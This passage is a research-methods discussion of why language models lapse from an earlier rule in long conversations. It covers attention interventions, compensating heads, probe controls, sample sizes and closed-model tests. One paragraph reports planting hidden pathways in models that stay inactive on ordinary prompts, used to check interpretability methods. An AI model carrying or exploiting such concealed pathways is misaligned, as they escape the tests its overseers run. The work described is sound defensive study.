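Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a stronger version of the copying test in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, for tasks spread over several turns. They replaced each of Qwen3-8B's earlier replies with a neutral acknowledgement of the same length. This brought the model's predictions closer to those it made when given the whole task in one message, so the content of its earlier replies had contributed to the difference.

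| Test | Lost attention | Request treated as an update | Copying earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add neutral text between rule and question | More lapses if dilution is the reason | Little change | Little change |
| Say that the rule covers later requests | Little change | Far fewer lapses | Little change |
| Replace brand names in earlier replies | Little change | Little change | Far fewer lapses |
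| Block the answer from earlier brand names | Little change | Little change | Fewer lapses |
| Restore the rule's share to the compliant level | Far fewer lapses | Little change | Little change |
| Lower the share in compliant runs to the failing level | More lapses | Little change | Little change |
| Block the rule in failing runs | Little change | Depends on how the model set the rule aside | Stronger lean towards brands |

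The columns can overlap. If a model has come to represent the rule as no longer applying, later heads may attend to it less, so a low share could be a result of that update and not a separate cause. If clarifying the rule prevents lapses and also raises attention to it, the researcher can test this by keeping the clarified wording but holding the rule's share at its earlier, lower level. If the lapses return, the clarification worked through attention. If they don't, the extra attention was unnecessary.

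### Interventions outside the normal range

Blocking or boosting attention can put a model into states it never reaches in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that this is common across many methods. Often it is harmless, because the unusual part of the state doesn't affect later layers. But it can activate a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, which produces the expected answer for the wrong reason.

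Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily this happens by planting hidden pathways in four models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt. They then trained interventions to find a direction in the hidden state that would change "he" to "she" or the reverse. For the three kinds of pathway that caused unusual activity in individual neurons, 81% to 100% of the successful interventions relied mainly on the planted pathways. Measuring how far an altered state was from its nearest normal neighbour didn't help identify these interventions, since the states they produced were often closer to normal.

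In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for one restricted search on a grammar task. A brand test that copies whole states from natural runs is probably less prone to this problem than one that searches for the most effective change. Liu and Chen's check is still worth running. It keeps later neurons within their ordinary ranges and measures how much of the effect remains. The check worked well when the unusual activity was visible in single neurons, but was much less reliable when only the combination of neurons was unusual.

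Masking filler text can give misleading results. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) hid irrelevant text from two models but kept the other tokens in their original positions. Performance still fell by at least 7.9% at 30,000 hidden tokens, and the paper concluded that length alone does harm. When Liu applied this masking to the retrieval task, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, although the same text did no harm when left unmasked. Liu attributes the drop to the long gaps between positions, which never occur in training. Hiding the middle of the phone conversation therefore wouldn't fairly imitate a short one.

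### When other heads compensate

Removing one head may have little effect because other heads perform the same function. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small, using a task about who received an object. Removing heads one at a time hardly distinguished the backups from other heads (AUROC 0.60). After the researchers removed the three main heads, the backups were much easier to distinguish (AUROC 0.94).

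Ahmad and colleagues argue that apparent compensation often involves components that were active all along. Suppose a head lowers the brand gap by 4 and a later component always cancels 30% of that, or 1.2, leaving a net reduction of 2.8. If the researcher removes the head, the later component has nothing to cancel, so the gap rises by 2.8 instead of 4. The component has only stopped opposing the head, though it seems to have started compensating for the removal. In their true-or-false task, 68 of 81 components responded in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it.

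On either account, the main knockouts and boosts should cover all heads, with tests of smaller groups afterwards.

### Choosing heads after seeing the result

With 1,024 heads and a 5% significance level, about 51 heads would appear to matter even if none did.

Researchers should choose heads on one set of conversations and test them on another. Huang used 100 copying tasks to pick the five most important of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. On 100 new tasks, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for other heads in the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of either kind had as large an effect. But Huang couldn't show that the heads were specific to copying. They also seemed to matter for arithmetic, and the difference between the two tasks became weaker in a larger repeat.

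Huang also found an easily repeated error in existing code meant to switch off one head. The code acted after the model had mixed the outputs of all the heads. The five heads it ranked as most important included none of the top five from the corrected version.

Attention maps can still help narrow the search. *ObserverBench* (2026) ranked a model's 784 heads by attention, removed each of the top 32 on separate prompts, and selected eight. It then confirmed their effect on 256 new prompts by comparing them with control heads from the same layers that had similar attention patterns and output sizes. For the brand rule, heads could be ranked by how much they attend to the restriction just before a product name appears.

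As a broader check, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the whole analysis on networks with random weights. If the analysis produces equally convincing explanations for those networks, its result for the trained model means little.

### Probes and what the model uses

A probe can help show whether information about the rule reached the answer. The researcher trains the probe on hidden states from conversations with the rule and conversations with the neutral placeholder, then tests it on new conversations. If the probe detects the rule in runs where the model failed to follow it, the information was present, so the model probably hadn't lost access to it completely, though it may not have been using it.

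*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) shows that a model may not rely on information that probes can read from its hidden states. In small models that process nested brackets, probes could read the nesting depth, a distance, and which bracket was due to close next. Removing information about depth or distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the bracket that was due to close made it collapse.

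Using a probe to decide which part of a hidden state to change is also risky. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe for truthfulness into smaller features. The features most aligned with the probe were often not the ones that drove the model's answers. Selecting features by both their alignment and how active they were changed the model's behaviour nearly three times as often.

Random directions are too weak a control here. Eftekharizadeh studied whether models use a misleading hint when they explain an answer. In one model, a direction that predicted the hint very well had a larger effect than a random direction with similar geometry, but a direction trained on scrambled hint labels produced 61% to 76% of the first direction's effect. The brand test needs the same control, a probe trained after shuffling which conversations contained the rule.

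### How many conversations?

Suppose compliance is 78% without a boost and 91% with it, as in Xiang's eight-turn French test. At the usual 5% significance level, a study that should detect such a difference 80% of the time needs this many conversations in each condition:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{7.84\times(0.172+0.082)}{0.13^2}\approx 118$$

A slightly more exact formula gives 121, so about 120 conversations per condition is a reasonable target. Xiang had 32. The number needed falls sharply as the difference gets larger. Detecting the drop from 88.7% to 65.3% in *StateWise* would take about 47 conversations per condition, while detecting the drop from 90.9% to 90.0% that Zhu and Yuan observed would take about 17,000.

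Running the same conversations with and without the boost reduces the number of conversations needed. If the boost prevents a lapse in 15% of conversations and causes a lapse in 2%, about 77 conversations are enough, each run twice. Testing whether the rule's effect weakens with distance requires more conversations, because it compares four conditions, with and without the rule at both near and far distances. If compliance is 20% without the rule at either distance, and with the rule is 91% at the near distance and 78% at the far one, each condition needs about 270 conversations.

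These numbers are valid only if the conversations are independent. Six runs of each of 20 scripts make 120 conversations, but runs of the same script tend to give similar results. If the correlation between them is 0.3, the 120 runs contain about as much information as 48 independent ones. *Dead text or binding clause?* treats each of its 67 tasks as a unit to account for this. It also names one main test for each experiment in advance. For the brand claim, the main test should compare compliance after restoring the rule's share to the compliant level with compliance after the placebo boost.

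It is also a mistake to boost attention only in conversations that failed and count how many now succeed. If each conversation had a 78% chance of compliance, about 78% of the failed ones would comply on a second attempt without the boost. The researcher should either include every conversation or rerun the failed ones without the boost for comparison.

### What is possible with a closed model

With a closed model, researchers can run only the text experiments. They can usually supply an edited conversation through the developer interface, which lets them move the rule, replace it with a placeholder, clarify it, change the filler and remove brand names from earlier replies. The developer interface is better than a chat application, which might shorten or summarise the conversation without showing the result. If the interface also returns probabilities for possible next tokens, researchers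 may be able to estimate the gap in probability between brand names and generic words.

The method in *Dead text or binding clause?* needs no access to a model's internals. It generates pairs of answers, one with the rule and one with the placeholder, and stops when it has estimated the rule's effect with enough confidence or after 30 pairs. It used 21.2 samples on average. That is enough to detect a large effect, but the method treats differences under 20 points as close to zero, so it would miss the 13-point difference in the example above.

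Text experiments can give good evidence that the model treated the question as an update or copied its earlier replies. Lost attention is harder to establish this way. More lapses after neutral filler would fit dilution, but they would also fit a model that uses an old rule poorly even when it attends to it, because it had too little training on long conversations. The researcher could run the full test on an open model that shows the same pattern of lapses, though the closed model might produce that pattern in a different way.
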